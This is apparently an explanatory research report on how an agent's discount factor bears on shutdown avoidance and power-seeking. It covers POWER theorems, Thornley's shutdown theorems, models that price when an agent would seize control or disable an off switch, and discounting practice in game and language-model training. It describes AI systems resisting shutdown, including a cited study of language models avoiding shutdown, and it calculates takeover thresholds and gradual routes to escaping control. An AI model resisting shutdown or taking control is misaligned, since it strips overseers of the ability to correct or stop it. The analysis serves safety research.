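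Which version fits a real agent depends on what its goal covers. An agent that wants a forest to remain standing may value the world after its own shutdown as much as before, so it still gets reward after shutdown. Even a little impatience can then make it prefer an early shutdown to a slightly better outcome that comes later. An agent that cares only about points earned while running gets nothing more once it is off, so it would prefer an early shutdown only if it were impatient enough to outweigh all the points it would lose.

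The sign of the rewards matters too. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative, so continuing to run never lowers the agent's total reward. If every step brought a penalty and shutdown ended the penalties, an agent would have a reason to switch itself off, and a more patient agent would have a stronger reason. Neither result shows how much reward an agent would give up to keep running. Thornley's theorems on shutdown come closer to addressing that question.

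### POWER in a maze

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) measured POWER in a simulated maze shared by two agents, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI. The maze has 31 open cells on a 7-by-7 grid, which gives 961 combinations of positions. They drew the two agents' rewards independently, so neither had a built-in reason to help or harm the other. They first trained the human agent on many reward functions, then froze its policies and trained the AI against them, to represent an AI that learns much faster than people do.

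At γ = 0.1, the human's POWER was highest when the human was at a junction and the AI was in a dead end. In one comparison, moving the AI from a corridor to a junction while the human stayed in the same cell lowered the human's POWER from 0.680 to 0.653. Across all positions, the two agents' POWER had a correlation of −0.54, so positions that gave one agent more POWER usually gave the other less. The researchers repeated the experiment at γ = 0.99, and again with a rule that the agents could not occupy the same cell.

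| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents cannot share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

*Correlation between the two agents' POWER across positions.*

Impatience did not remove the agents' conflict over where they stood, and when they could share a cell, the correlation was more negative at γ = 0.1. But the correlation doesn't measure how much reward depends on the conflict, and the impatient agents had little reason to act on it. At γ = 0.1, the multiplier γ/(1−γ) turns the human's loss of 0.027 in POWER into a loss of 0.003 in discounted reward, when a single step can give a reward of up to 1. At γ = 0.99, the same loss of POWER would reduce discounted reward by 2.7.

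The effect of the rule against sharing a cell also depended on γ. At γ = 0.1, both agents had less POWER when they were next to each other, which gave them a common interest in keeping apart. At γ = 0.99, the AI's POWER was highest where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Harris and simonsdsuo report that signs of this trapping option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9 (an effective horizon of 10 steps).

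This is the most direct evidence here that impatience can remove a harmful strategy, but it comes from one corridor in one maze. The threshold presumably depends on how long the trap takes to set up and how long it holds. If the AI could have trapped the human in a single step, making the trap worthless might have required a much lower γ. The researchers say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, not a systematic study.

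### Do the theorems predict behaviour?

Critics question whether any of this counting can be used to predict what real AI systems will do. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raises five challenges to the theorems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concentrates on three.

The first objection develops the earlier point that proofs about avoiding shutdown give little support to claims about accumulating resources. The argument for catastrophic risk depends on AI systems seeking enough power to disempower humanity, whereas POWER is only the ability to achieve goals, and an agent might want it in order to save whales. I think this objection succeeds against the conjecture about resources, which needs its own argument. It is weaker against the shutdown results, because an AI that resists being switched off is a problem even if it has no plan to take over.

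The second objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it, at every discount factor. Defenders of the theorems can accept this, which would mean there is an easy way to make agents harmless. Alternatively, they can reply that a sensible agent would see all of Dreamland's states as much the same, but then the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour.

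The second reply would also undermine the case for impatience in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem. A lower γ reduces the guaranteed share of shutdown-avoiding goals only by reducing n, the number of states that pass the test. If n is a poor guide to what an agent will do, a fall in n is too.

The third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* gives the example of someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values produces a robber, but this doesn't mean the person could easily have become one. Adding more possible crimes would increase the number of criminal permutations without making the person more likely to commit a crime.

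Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some permutations more likely than others, but they warn that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar go further by ruling out goals that conflict with training. They still assume that training picks at random among the remaining goals, so the objection applies here too. An agent that has learned to respect its overseers might keep doing so in new situations, even though many other goals would fit its training equally well.

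*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which predates the 2026 critique, suggests a different limit on what such theorems can predict. It argues that they are more likely to predict an agent's behaviour when the agent has a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. If so, a discount rate would matter most where that chance exists.

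## How impatient must an agent be to accept being switched off?

Counting goals can suggest how many of them favour staying on, but not how much reward an agent would give up to stay on. That amount matters because humans may be able to make an agent lose reward by tampering with its off switch, even if they can't make tampering impossible. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why such an agent is hard to design, and the third connects an agent's patience to how much reward it would give up to tamper with the button.

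### When tampering is free

Impatience does not protect an off switch that an agent can disable without giving up any reward. In Thornley's First Theorem, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed or try to cause it to be pressed, and its choice affects only the chance of a press. An agent that prefers to stay on, however slightly, will reliably try to prevent the press. None of the theorem's six conditions limits how steeply the agent may discount, though one requires it to think at least one step ahead. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.01 still gives some weight to the next step's reward, so it would disable the switch if it lost no reward by doing so.

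A myopic agent, with γ = 0, gives no weight to future reward, but it may still refuse to switch itself off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an optimal agent won't choose to shut down if shutdown brings zero reward from then on and continuing is worth more. Continuing is worth more even at γ = 0 if the current step offers any positive reward. A myopic agent might therefore ignore an instruction to stop working even if it doesn't interfere with its off button, so humans would need a switch that works without the agent's help.

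### Thornley's Third Theorem

Tampering usually costs time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal. The Third Theorem concerns whether these costs are enough to deter it. Thornley represents how well the agent achieves its goals at each step by a number, its utility at that step, and makes four assumptions:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options it has.
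- Pareto Indifference: the agent is indifferent between two courses of events that have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.
- Completeness: given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.

The agent also needs what Thornley calls Minimal Patience. In at least one case, it must be willing to give up some utility e at an earlier step to gain m × e at a later one, and unwilling to take an extra e at the earlier step if it would then lose l × e at the later one. (Thornley writes k for m, but k here stands for the payoff multiple.) For an agent with discount factor γ, both m and l must exceed γ^(−d), where d is the number of steps between the two dates, which is the same threshold as for any other investment. Thornley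 expects that an agent without minimal patience would seem to us to be "flailing wildly".

The proof compares continuing to run with shutting down at the later step. Completeness leaves three possibilities:

1. The agent prefers continuing. By Minimal Patience, it would like even better to give up e now and gain m × e later. By Transitivity, it would rather make that sacrifice and keep running than keep e and shut down.
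2. The agent prefers shutting down. By Minimal Patience, it likes continuing better than taking an extra e now and losing l × e later. By Transitivity, it would rather forgo the extra e and shut down than take it and keep running.
3. The agent is indifferent, in which case both conclusions follow.

Thornley illustrates the first conclusion with an agent whose goal is to discover facts. To be of much use, the agent should prefer finding 101 facts at step 2 to finding 50 at step 1. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down at step 2 and running through step 2 without finding anything. Then it will give up 50 facts at step 1 to prevent shutdown at step 2, if this lets it find 101 facts instead.

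If the agent discounts exponentially, it would give up as many as 101γ facts for that extra step, which is about 10 facts at γ = 0.1, 50.5 at γ = 0.5 and 91 at γ = 0.9. An agent with γ = 0.49 would refuse to give up 50 and accept the shutdown. But it would also choose 50 facts now over 101 at the next step when nobody was threatening to switch it off, so in this example an agent patient enough to be useful is also willing to tamper.

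Thornley concludes that, in general, a more patient agent is potentially more useful but will also sacrifice more utility to control its off switch. The same is true if the agent wants to be switched off. For example, an agent that expects a utility of −10 at the next step, and counts shutdown as 0, would sacrifice up to 9 units of utility now to cause a shutdown at γ = 0.9, but only 5 at γ = 0.5.

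The theorem alone doesn't establish how much an agent would sacrifice to avoid shutdown. In the first case of the proof, sacrificing e also brings a later gain of m × e, and Minimal Patience means that the agent would have accepted this trade even without a threat of shutdown. So the proof doesn't show that the agent would give up e merely to go on as before. Whether it would depends on how much reward the shutdown would cut off.

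Thornley calls impatient agents a promising approach, but warns that every degree of impatience will limit an agent's usefulness or its willingness to accept shutdown. He thinks the key question is whether humans can keep the actual sacrifice required for tampering greater than the agent would accept. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a work of legal scholarship on stopping AI agents, discusses the same trade-off and quotes Thornley's condition on tampering.

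### Putting a price on the off switch

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, offers a model simple enough to calculate the price. An agent receives a reward r at every step. While humans are in control, they switch it off for good with probability p per step. If the agent never resists, its expected discounted reward is

r + γ(1−p)r + γ²(1−p)²r + … = r/(1 − γ(1−p)).

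The agent can instead take control immediately. This has a one-time cost C and uses up the current step, so the agent earns nothing until the next one. After that, it receives r at every step with no risk of shutdown. Taking control is therefore worth

−C + γr + γ²r + … = −C + γr/(1−γ).

Start with C = 0. The agent is indifferent when the two values are equal. Cancelling r and cross-multiplying gives

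(1−p)γ² − 2γ + 1 = 0,

and the solution below 1 is

γ\* = (1−√p)/(1−p).

An agent takes control when its discount factor γ is above the threshold γ\*. The formula for γ\* simplifies to 1/(1+√p), so the effective horizon at the threshold is 1 + 1/√p steps.

| Shutdown probability p | Average steps until shutdown | Threshold γ\* | Effective horizon at γ\* (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.59 | 2.4 |
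| 0.1 | 10 | 0.76 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.99 | 101 |

At p = 0.01, the agent would run for 100 steps on average, but it accepts the risk of shutdown only if its effective horizon is below 11 steps. A designer can allow more patience when shutdown is unlikely. Even if shutdown is certain at the next step, γ\* is 0.5, so in this model an agent with γ below 0.5 never takes control.

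Saklakov also claims, more broadly, that a misaligned agent has a positive incentive to take control for almost all reward functions. This conflicts with his own thresholds, under which an impatient agent can have good reason to leave humans in control. He bases the claim on the work of Turner and colleagues, but their shutdown result holds only for an agent that doesn't discount.

When taking control has a cost, the agent is willing to pay up to

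C\* = γ/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1−p)),

measured in steps' worth of reward. Saklakov finds that C\* is 48.75 at γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, and 3.74 at γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1. At γ = 0.5 and p = 0.5 it is −0.33, so the agent would need a subsidy before it took control. With p held at 0.01, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 raises C\* from 48.75 to about 908.

C\* understates the full price, because the agent also loses the reward of the step it spends taking control. With that step included, the most it will give up is

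γp / ((1−γ)(1 − γ(1−p))).

| Discount factor γ | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 91 | 98 |

*Most reward the agent would give up to remove the risk of shutdown, in steps' worth of reward (calculated from Saklakov's model).*

Saklakov's γ\* is the discount factor at which an agent would give up at most one step's reward to disable its switch. The threshold therefore depends on his assumption that taking control uses up a whole step. If an agent with γ = 0.5 and p = 0.01 could disable its switch while carrying on with its task, it would do so only if it lost less than 2% of one step's reward. If tampering lost it no reward, any γ above 0 would be enough to make it tamper, as in Thornley's First Theorem.

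A good lock can help deter the agent. Suppose the agent gets no reward while it breaks the lock, and humans may still switch it off during that time. At p = 0.01, a lock that takes one step to break is enough to deter an agent with γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 the lock has to hold for 35 steps, and at γ = 0.999 for 217. If the agent can work on its task while breaking the lock, without losing any reward, the lock won't deter it, however long it holds.

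Operators who grow worried about a safe agent can make it unsafe. An agent with γ = 0.85 leaves humans in control when p is 0.01, because γ\* is then 0.91. If its operators become worried and raise p to 0.05, γ\* falls to 0.82 and the agent takes control. Saklakov describes a similar escalation, in which humans who know that the agent loses nothing by fighting have reason to switch it off first. Peaceful coexistence is therefore stable only when the agent would lose by taking control. Impatience could secure that peace only if humans also knew how impatient the agent was.

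### What if control brings more reward?

Saklakov assumes that after taking control, the agent earns the same reward per step as before. But an agent that has escaped its overseers might also take over more computers or give itself more time to pursue its goal. Suppose its reward per step rises to k times the old level. Taking control is then worth −C + γkr/(1−γ), so it pays when

k > ((1−γ)/γ) × (1/(1 − γ(1−p)) + C/r).

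At γ = 0.5, p = 0.5 and C = 0, the agent does better by taking control once k exceeds 1.33. An agent that would never take control in Saklakov's version therefore does so here if it can increase its reward by just over a third. This extension and its figures are an original calculation, not part of Saklakov's paper.

| Discount factor γ | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
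| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.82 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.02 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

*The payoff multiple k above which control pays when C = 0.*

When the threshold is below 1, the agent would accept a lower reward to avoid shutdown. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.5, it would take control even if this cut its reward per step by 97%. At γ = 0.5 or below, the threshold depends much less on p. The threshold never exceeds 1/γ, the multiple that justifies a one-step wait when there is no risk of shutdown. Because an impatient agent takes control mainly for the extra reward, rather than to survive as a patient one does, lowering p would do little to reassure humans about an impatient agent that stood to gain a great deal from control.

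Increasing the reward an agent must give up to take control helps more. If it must give up three steps' worth of reward, the threshold at γ = 0.5 and p = 0.5 rises from 1.33 to 4.33. An agent that could multiply its reward by ten would still take control.

Saklakov also assumes that a takeover attempt always succeeds. If it succeeds with probability q, and humans switch the agent off for good when it fails, the agent needs 1/q times the k in the table. At γ = 0.5 and p = 0.5, an even chance of success raises the required k from 1.33 to 2.67. The risk of failure does much less to restrain a patient agent in serious danger of shutdown. With k = 1 and γ = 0.99, an agent that faces a 1% risk of shutdown per step attempts a takeover if its chance of success is above 51%. If the risk is 10% per step, the chance of success only has to be above 9.3%.

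A designer could also try to make cooperation more rewarding. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) describes an agent that earns one reward for its own task and another for bringing water to people who ask. An overseer cuts off the agent's reward if it proposes something harmful, but the agent can disable the overseer, which takes one step. With γ = 0.95 and an even chance of a request at each step, the agent disables the overseer if the reward for helping is less than 82% of the reward for its own task. In Balogh's simulations, agents frequently disabled this kind of overseer when the reward for their own task was 6 per step. They almost never disabled an overseer that only corrected their mistakes, because that overseer did the helping for them.

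In this model, an impatient agent needs a much smaller reward to cooperate. At γ = 0.5, the required reward for helping in Balogh's formula falls from 82% of the agent's own reward to 8%. As γ approaches 1, the figure approaches 100%. A designer who wants a patient agent to tolerate its overseer therefore has to increase the reward for helping whenever the agent's own task becomes more rewarding.

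Potapov (2026) objects in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* that p, C and r would not stay fixed. An advanced AI might cooperate with humans while it builds an industrial base in space, gradually escaping the risk of shutdown without a fight. Early conflict would cut it off from the factories it still needed. Potapov concludes that patience can strengthen the case for cooperation, because a patient agent has more to gain from eventual independence.

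Potapov doesn't quantify the argument, but Saklakov's model makes it possible to do so. Suppose the agent faces a 1% risk of shutdown per step for 50 steps, and none after that. At γ = 0.99, ending the risk after 50 steps lowers the most reward the agent would give up to take control immediately from 48.75 steps' worth to 30.5. The prospect of independence therefore weakens the incentive to fight but doesn't remove it. At γ = 0.9, the same prospect changes the value of cooperating by less than 0.1%, because the agent gives almost no weight to rewards 50 steps away. An impatient agent would need other reasons to cooperate. Even if the peaceful route works, it ends with an AI that humans can no longer switch off.

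### What a request to shut down changes

In these models, the agent doesn't care what humans want and learns nothing from their wish to stop it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) questions whether this fits the agents that matter most, those that would cause a catastrophe unless they shut down. Thorstad compares them to a dog that wants to eat something unpleasant but drops it when told to. He extends Thornley's First Theorem with a stage in which humans can ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button.

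The shutdown request can affect the agent's decision in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on may lead to disaster, so the agent may come to prefer shutdown. And if the agent cares about people's wishes, it will see a difference between obeying the request and resisting it. Thornley's First Theorem excludes agents that care about this difference through a condition called Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, under which the agent cares whether it has tampered with the button only because of the results. Thorstad disputes only this one of the theorem's six conditions.

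Thorstad doesn't discuss the Third Theorem, which doesn't use the disputed condition, but his objection still affects it through its assumption of Pareto Indifference. This assumption requires the agent to see two courses of events as equally good if they have the same utilities and the same time of shutdown, even if the agent disobeys a request in only one of them. An agent that objected to disobedience itself would violate this assumption, so the theorem would not apply to it.

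If the agent's dislike of disobedience instead lowers its utility, the theorem still applies, and the dislike adds to what the agent loses by tampering. In Saklakov's model, it would form part of C. At p = 0.01, it would have to outweigh 48.75 steps' worth of reward to restrain an agent with γ = 0.99, and about 908 steps' worth to restrain one with γ = 0.999. Thorstad's objection is therefore a reason to expect agents to lose more by tampering, but more patient agents will still accept larger losses to do it.

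Thornley doubts that training can make an aversion to tampering general or strong enough. An agent that has learned not to block access to its shutdown button might still talk people out of pressing it, build a decoy or get other agents to interfere. Thorstad replies that designers need to train this specific aversion only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. If Thornley is right, impatience could still help, because an impatient agent has less reason to look for ways of tampering that its training missed.

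Experiments with language models don't settle the dispute. Thorstad discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked on maths problems and were told partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

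That changing the wording had such large effects suggests the models were mostly trying to follow unclear instructions, not protecting rewards in the distant future. A high discount rate might not have helped, since the next maths problem was only a few steps away. The study also involved no serious harm, so it is weak evidence of how an agent would respond to a warning of catastrophe.

Impatience could make an agent less responsive to such a warning. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and concludes from a shutdown request that continuing will cause a loss of 1,000 after 20 steps. At γ = 0.99, the discounted loss is about 818, against about 18 for the rewards before it, so the agent prefers to shut down. At γ = 0.5, the discounted loss is about 0.001, against about 2 for the rewards. The impatient agent would give up less reward to resist the shutdown, but the warning gives it almost no reason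 to comply.

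## How are discount rates set in practice?

In Saklakov's model, an agent with γ below 0.5 never takes control from its overseers. Few working systems have a γ that low, and engineers usually choose a value between 0.95 and 1. The developers discussed below explain their choices by training speed, stability, performance or the amount of computation required, and none cites safety. Limiting an agent's patience to keep it safe does not appear to be standard practice, though somebody may have tried it without publishing.

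### Why engineers discount

Discounting keeps endless sums of rewards finite. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) calls it "a kind of mathematical hack" dating back to Richard Bellman, who developed much of the theory of sequential choice in the 1950s. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) gives a second purpose: discounting makes agents reach their goals faster, because rewards that arrive sooner are discounted less.

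Other reasons have to do with learning. An agent judges an action by the discounted sum of the rewards that followed it, and part of that sum is luck. If the luck in each step's reward is independent with variance 1, the sum has variance 1/(1−γ²). That is about 5 at γ = 0.9, 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999, so an agent with a higher γ needs far more experience to average out the noise.

A long horizon also makes it harder to work out which action led to a reward, a problem known as credit assignment. The engine controller described earlier acts 10 times within its horizon of 100 time units. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* explains that acting at every time unit would make learning more difficult, because any of 100 actions could then have led to the reward.

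These reasons pull against performance on long tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* describes agents that adjust the settings of a search algorithm while it runs. A higher γ helped them plan over long runs but made their learning less stable. An engineer in this position has reason to raise γ as far as the learning method can bear. (A low γ can also protect against overfitting when data are scarce.)

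### Horizons in game-playing systems

DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play Atari games from screen images. It used γ = 0.99 and chose an action every fourth frame, or 15 times a second, so its effective horizon was about 7 seconds. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, a later system that learns its own model of a game and plans with it. DeepMind's published pseudocode for MuZero sets γ to 0.997 on Atari, for a horizon of 22 seconds, and to 1 in the board games, which always end.

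OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, needed a much longer horizon. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the system acted every 0.133 seconds. OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during an early training run. The system used a learning algorithm called PPO. For comparison, OpenAI calculated that the longest half-life in the paper introducing PPO was half a second.

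| System | γ | Seconds per step | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN on Atari | 0.99 | 0.067 | 7 seconds |
| MuZero on Atari | 0.997 | 0.067 | 22 seconds |
| OpenAI Five, start of an early run | 0.998 | 0.133 | 67 seconds |
| OpenAI Five, end of that run | 0.9997 | 0.133 | 7 minutes |
| OpenAI Five, final setting | 0.9998 | 0.133 | 14 minutes |

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) took an agent trained with a horizon of 3 minutes and continued its training with different horizons. Its win rate rose with the horizon up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, but each increase brought a smaller gain. The longest horizon was not essential, though. They trained a second agent from scratch in the final version of the game, and its horizon was only 6 minutes when it reached a win rate of over 98% against OpenAI Five.

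Berner and colleagues also report that early in training, OpenAI Five preferred large fights to accumulating resources for later, and had no way to recover if it fell behind. Later it concentrated resources in its strongest heroes, and when it was behind, it avoided fights and gathered more resources. One would expect this change from a longer horizon, but Berner and colleagues don't attribute it to γ. The agent was also improving in other ways, and its reward function included a direct reward for collecting resources.

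All these agents discount very steeply in calendar time. A horizon of 14 minutes corresponds to a discount rate of about 37,500 per year, far higher than the 253 per year that was enough in the earlier example to deter an agent from a break-in that would double its reward after a day. OpenAI Five still gathered gold, because gold increases reward within minutes.

### Schedules and automatic tuning

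François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst raised γ during training before OpenAI did. In *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), they found that a DQN needed significantly fewer learning steps if γ increased gradually to its final value. When they also varied the learning rate, their version beat the original DQN in several experiments. They relate the benefit to the instability of neural networks that learn from their own estimates of future reward. Under such a schedule, the agent is impatient only early in training.

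An algorithm can also choose γ by itself. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) describes the general method, which has two levels:

1. The agent updates its policy several times, using the current γ.
2. The tuner scores the updated agent with a second measure of performance, the outer loss.
3. The tuner differentiates through the updates to find how a slightly different γ would have changed that score.
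4. It adjusts γ in the direction that improves the score, and the cycle repeats.

*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that tuning the settings of the discounted sum in this way gave much higher performance on 57 Atari games than earlier systems. But the tuner can get stuck when γ starts too low. *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* (2022) tested this by starting γ at 0.95 or 0.8 in tasks that required long-term planning. In the simpler task, standard tuners failed to raise γ, and their agents settled on short-sighted behaviour. The tuners succeeded once they had a separate estimator of future reward for computing the outer loss.

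The researchers saw an agent that stayed impatient as a problem to correct. A safety designer would worry about losing that impatience, because a working tuner will lower a high discount rate whenever a more patient agent scores better. The designer would have to hold γ constant or build the desired impatience into the outer loss.

### Language models are mostly trained without discounting

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In reinforcement learning, each token usually counts as one action, and the model often receives a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer. In a survey of the field, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. Every response has a maximum length, so the sum of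 rewards is finite even without discounting.

If the reward R arrives at the end of a response of T tokens, its value when the model has written t tokens is

γ^(T−t−1) × R.

At γ = 1, the discounted reward is R, however long the response. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that a correct answer of 300,000 tokens then counts as much as one of 300. At γ = 0.9999 per token, the short answer would keep 97% of its reward, but the long one would keep about one part in 10 trillion.

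Individual projects are consistent with the survey. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) found that plain PPO with γ = 1 was enough to scale up training on reasoning tasks. Agents that take many turns often use the same value. *EPO* (2025) used it for text-based household and science tasks, and *Building Autonomous GUI Navigation via Agentic-Q Estimation and Step-Wise Policy Optimization* (2026) used it for an agent that operates graphical interfaces. Software defaults differ between fields in the same way. The default γ is 1.0 in ModelScope's *trinity.algorithm.advantage_fn.ppo_advantage* module, part of a library for training language models, and 0.99 in nnx-ppo, a general-purpose PPO library.

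Training with γ = 1 can still favour short or long answers. Another PPO setting, λ, controls how far credit for an outcome spreads back to earlier tokens. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that when λ is below 1, as it often is, PPO favours shorter answers if the reward is positive and longer ones if it is negative.

Nor does γ = 1 reward planning without limit, because the end of the task acts as a fixed deadline of the kind discussed earlier. Gathering resources pays in training if they improve the current answer, while resources that outlast the task earn nothing. As tasks get longer, more kinds of accumulation can pay off before the deadline. (Whether a trained model's own preferences also stop at the deadline is a separate question.)

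### Language-model agents that do discount

Some developers set γ below 1 to save time and computing power. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) is an agent that searches the web and takes 23 reasoning steps per task on average. If it succeeds after T steps with a reward r, step i receives r × γ^(T−i), so early steps receive more in shorter searches. Moonshot AI doesn't publish the value of γ or measure its effect separately. If γ were 0.95, the first step would receive 63% of the reward in a 10-step search and 32% in a 23-step one.

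*GEM* (2025) shows the effect in a simple game. A small language model guessed a number between 1 and 50 and was told after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. With a lower γ, it used fewer turns, approaching the roughly 5.6 that binary search, the best strategy, requires. *GEM* also gives a technical reason why discounting is rare. A popular training method called GRPO compares whole attempts at the same task and normally gives every step of an attempt the same credit, which rules out a discount between steps. Developers who use GRPO have often limited the number of turns instead.

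Kevin-32B, a model that writes kernels (small programs for graphics processors), uses the lowest value here. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) let the model revise each kernel over several turns and scored every version for correctness and speed. They first rewarded each turn only for its own kernel, which amounts to γ = 0. This failed to reward weak early versions that led to fast ones later. They also tried giving every turn the best score of the whole attempt, but this ignored what each turn had contributed. As a compromise, they rewarded each turn with the discounted sum of its own score and all later ones.

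Baronio and colleagues trained Kevin with γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8, and the model improved more over eight turns with 0.4. That value gives a horizon of only 1.7 turns, but the model can write thousands of tokens in a turn, and the discount doesn't apply within one. Kevin's best kernels ran on average 1.10 times as fast as the standard software, compared with 0.85 times for a model trained on single turns. They don't report a run with γ = 1, so this comparison shows the benefit of counting later turns more than the benefit of discounting them. Even at γ = 0.4, a broken kernel earns 0.56 if it leads to one scoring 1.4 on the next turn, so the agent still has reason to give up reward on one turn for more on the next.

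### Does discounting lower performance?

The answer depends on how strong the discount is. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, analyse tasks with a single reward for a correct result. If a policy succeeds with probability p and its successful attempts take L steps on average, its discounted value for γ close to 1 is approximately

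p × (1 − (1−γ)(L−1)).

When γ is close enough to 1, the best policy first maximises the chance of success, p, and then minimises the length of the route, L. With a lower γ, the agent may accept a lower chance of success to finish sooner. For example, an agent with γ = 0.7 prefers an 80% chance of success now to certain success one step later, because the later success is worth only 0.7.

In their experiments, Ayoub and colleagues discounted only the tokens a model used for reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, one model's responses became 22% shorter and another's 13% shorter, with almost no change in accuracy. This is partly because they chose the lowest γ that did not reduce accuracy in training. In a further test, lower values of γ did reduce accuracy.

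A fixed discount did more damage in *ProCredit* (2026). Ma, Zhu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve operating several apps, and rewarded each turn for the progress it made.

| Model size (parameters) | Tasks completed at γ = 0.95 | Tasks completed at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% |

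The gain for the smallest model is close to the variation between training runs, but the gains for the other two models are larger. Ma and colleagues call discounting a "length tax". The models trained with it learned to take fewer turns, and most of the losses were on medium and hard tasks, which need more turns.

The same discounting would discourage an agent from accumulating resources within a task. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.95 could spend 20 extra turns acquiring computing power or access rights before starting work. The delay would cut the value of success to 36%, so it would be worthwhile only if the resources made success at least 2.8 times as likely. At γ = 1, any increase in the chance of success would justify the delay. But an agent that needed 20 turns to read the instructions would lose just as much value, and the results on AppWorld suggest that such losses are real.

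### Is the discount factor part of the goal?

In finance, the discount rate is usually part of the goal. A company appraising an investment discounts at its cost of capital because money that arrives later is worth less to it, and governments publish rates for appraising public projects. The UK Treasury's *Green Book* of 2003 set a rate of 3.5% a year, which halves the weight of a benefit for about every 20 years of delay. US guidance from the same year recommended that agencies use 3% and 7%. Governments revise these rates from time to time, but an AI agent with rates like these would be very patient. Even at 7%, it would gain by accumulating any resource that doubled in less than about ten years.

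In reinforcement learning, designers often want good performance over the whole task and use discounting only as a means to that end. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue that discounting is a poor means in continuing tasks, which have no natural end. The paper draws on the treatment of the same problem in the field's standard textbook, which Richard Sutton, one of the paper's co-authors, wrote with Andrew Barto.

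Their argument starts from the definition of an optimal policy under discounting, which is one that does at least as well as every other policy from every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate choice for each state, but a neural network has to generalise across states and can't represent every policy. Among the policies it can represent, one may do better from some states and another from others, and the definition gives no way to choose between them.

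A designer could settle this by averaging the discounted values over states, weighting each state by how often the agent visits it in the long run. But γ then drops out. If the agent's starting state follows those long-run frequencies, so does its state at every later step, and its expected reward is the same average r̄ each time. The discounted sum is therefore

r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1−γ).

The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest average reward ranks first whatever γ is. Naik and colleagues conclude that designers should maximise average reward directly.

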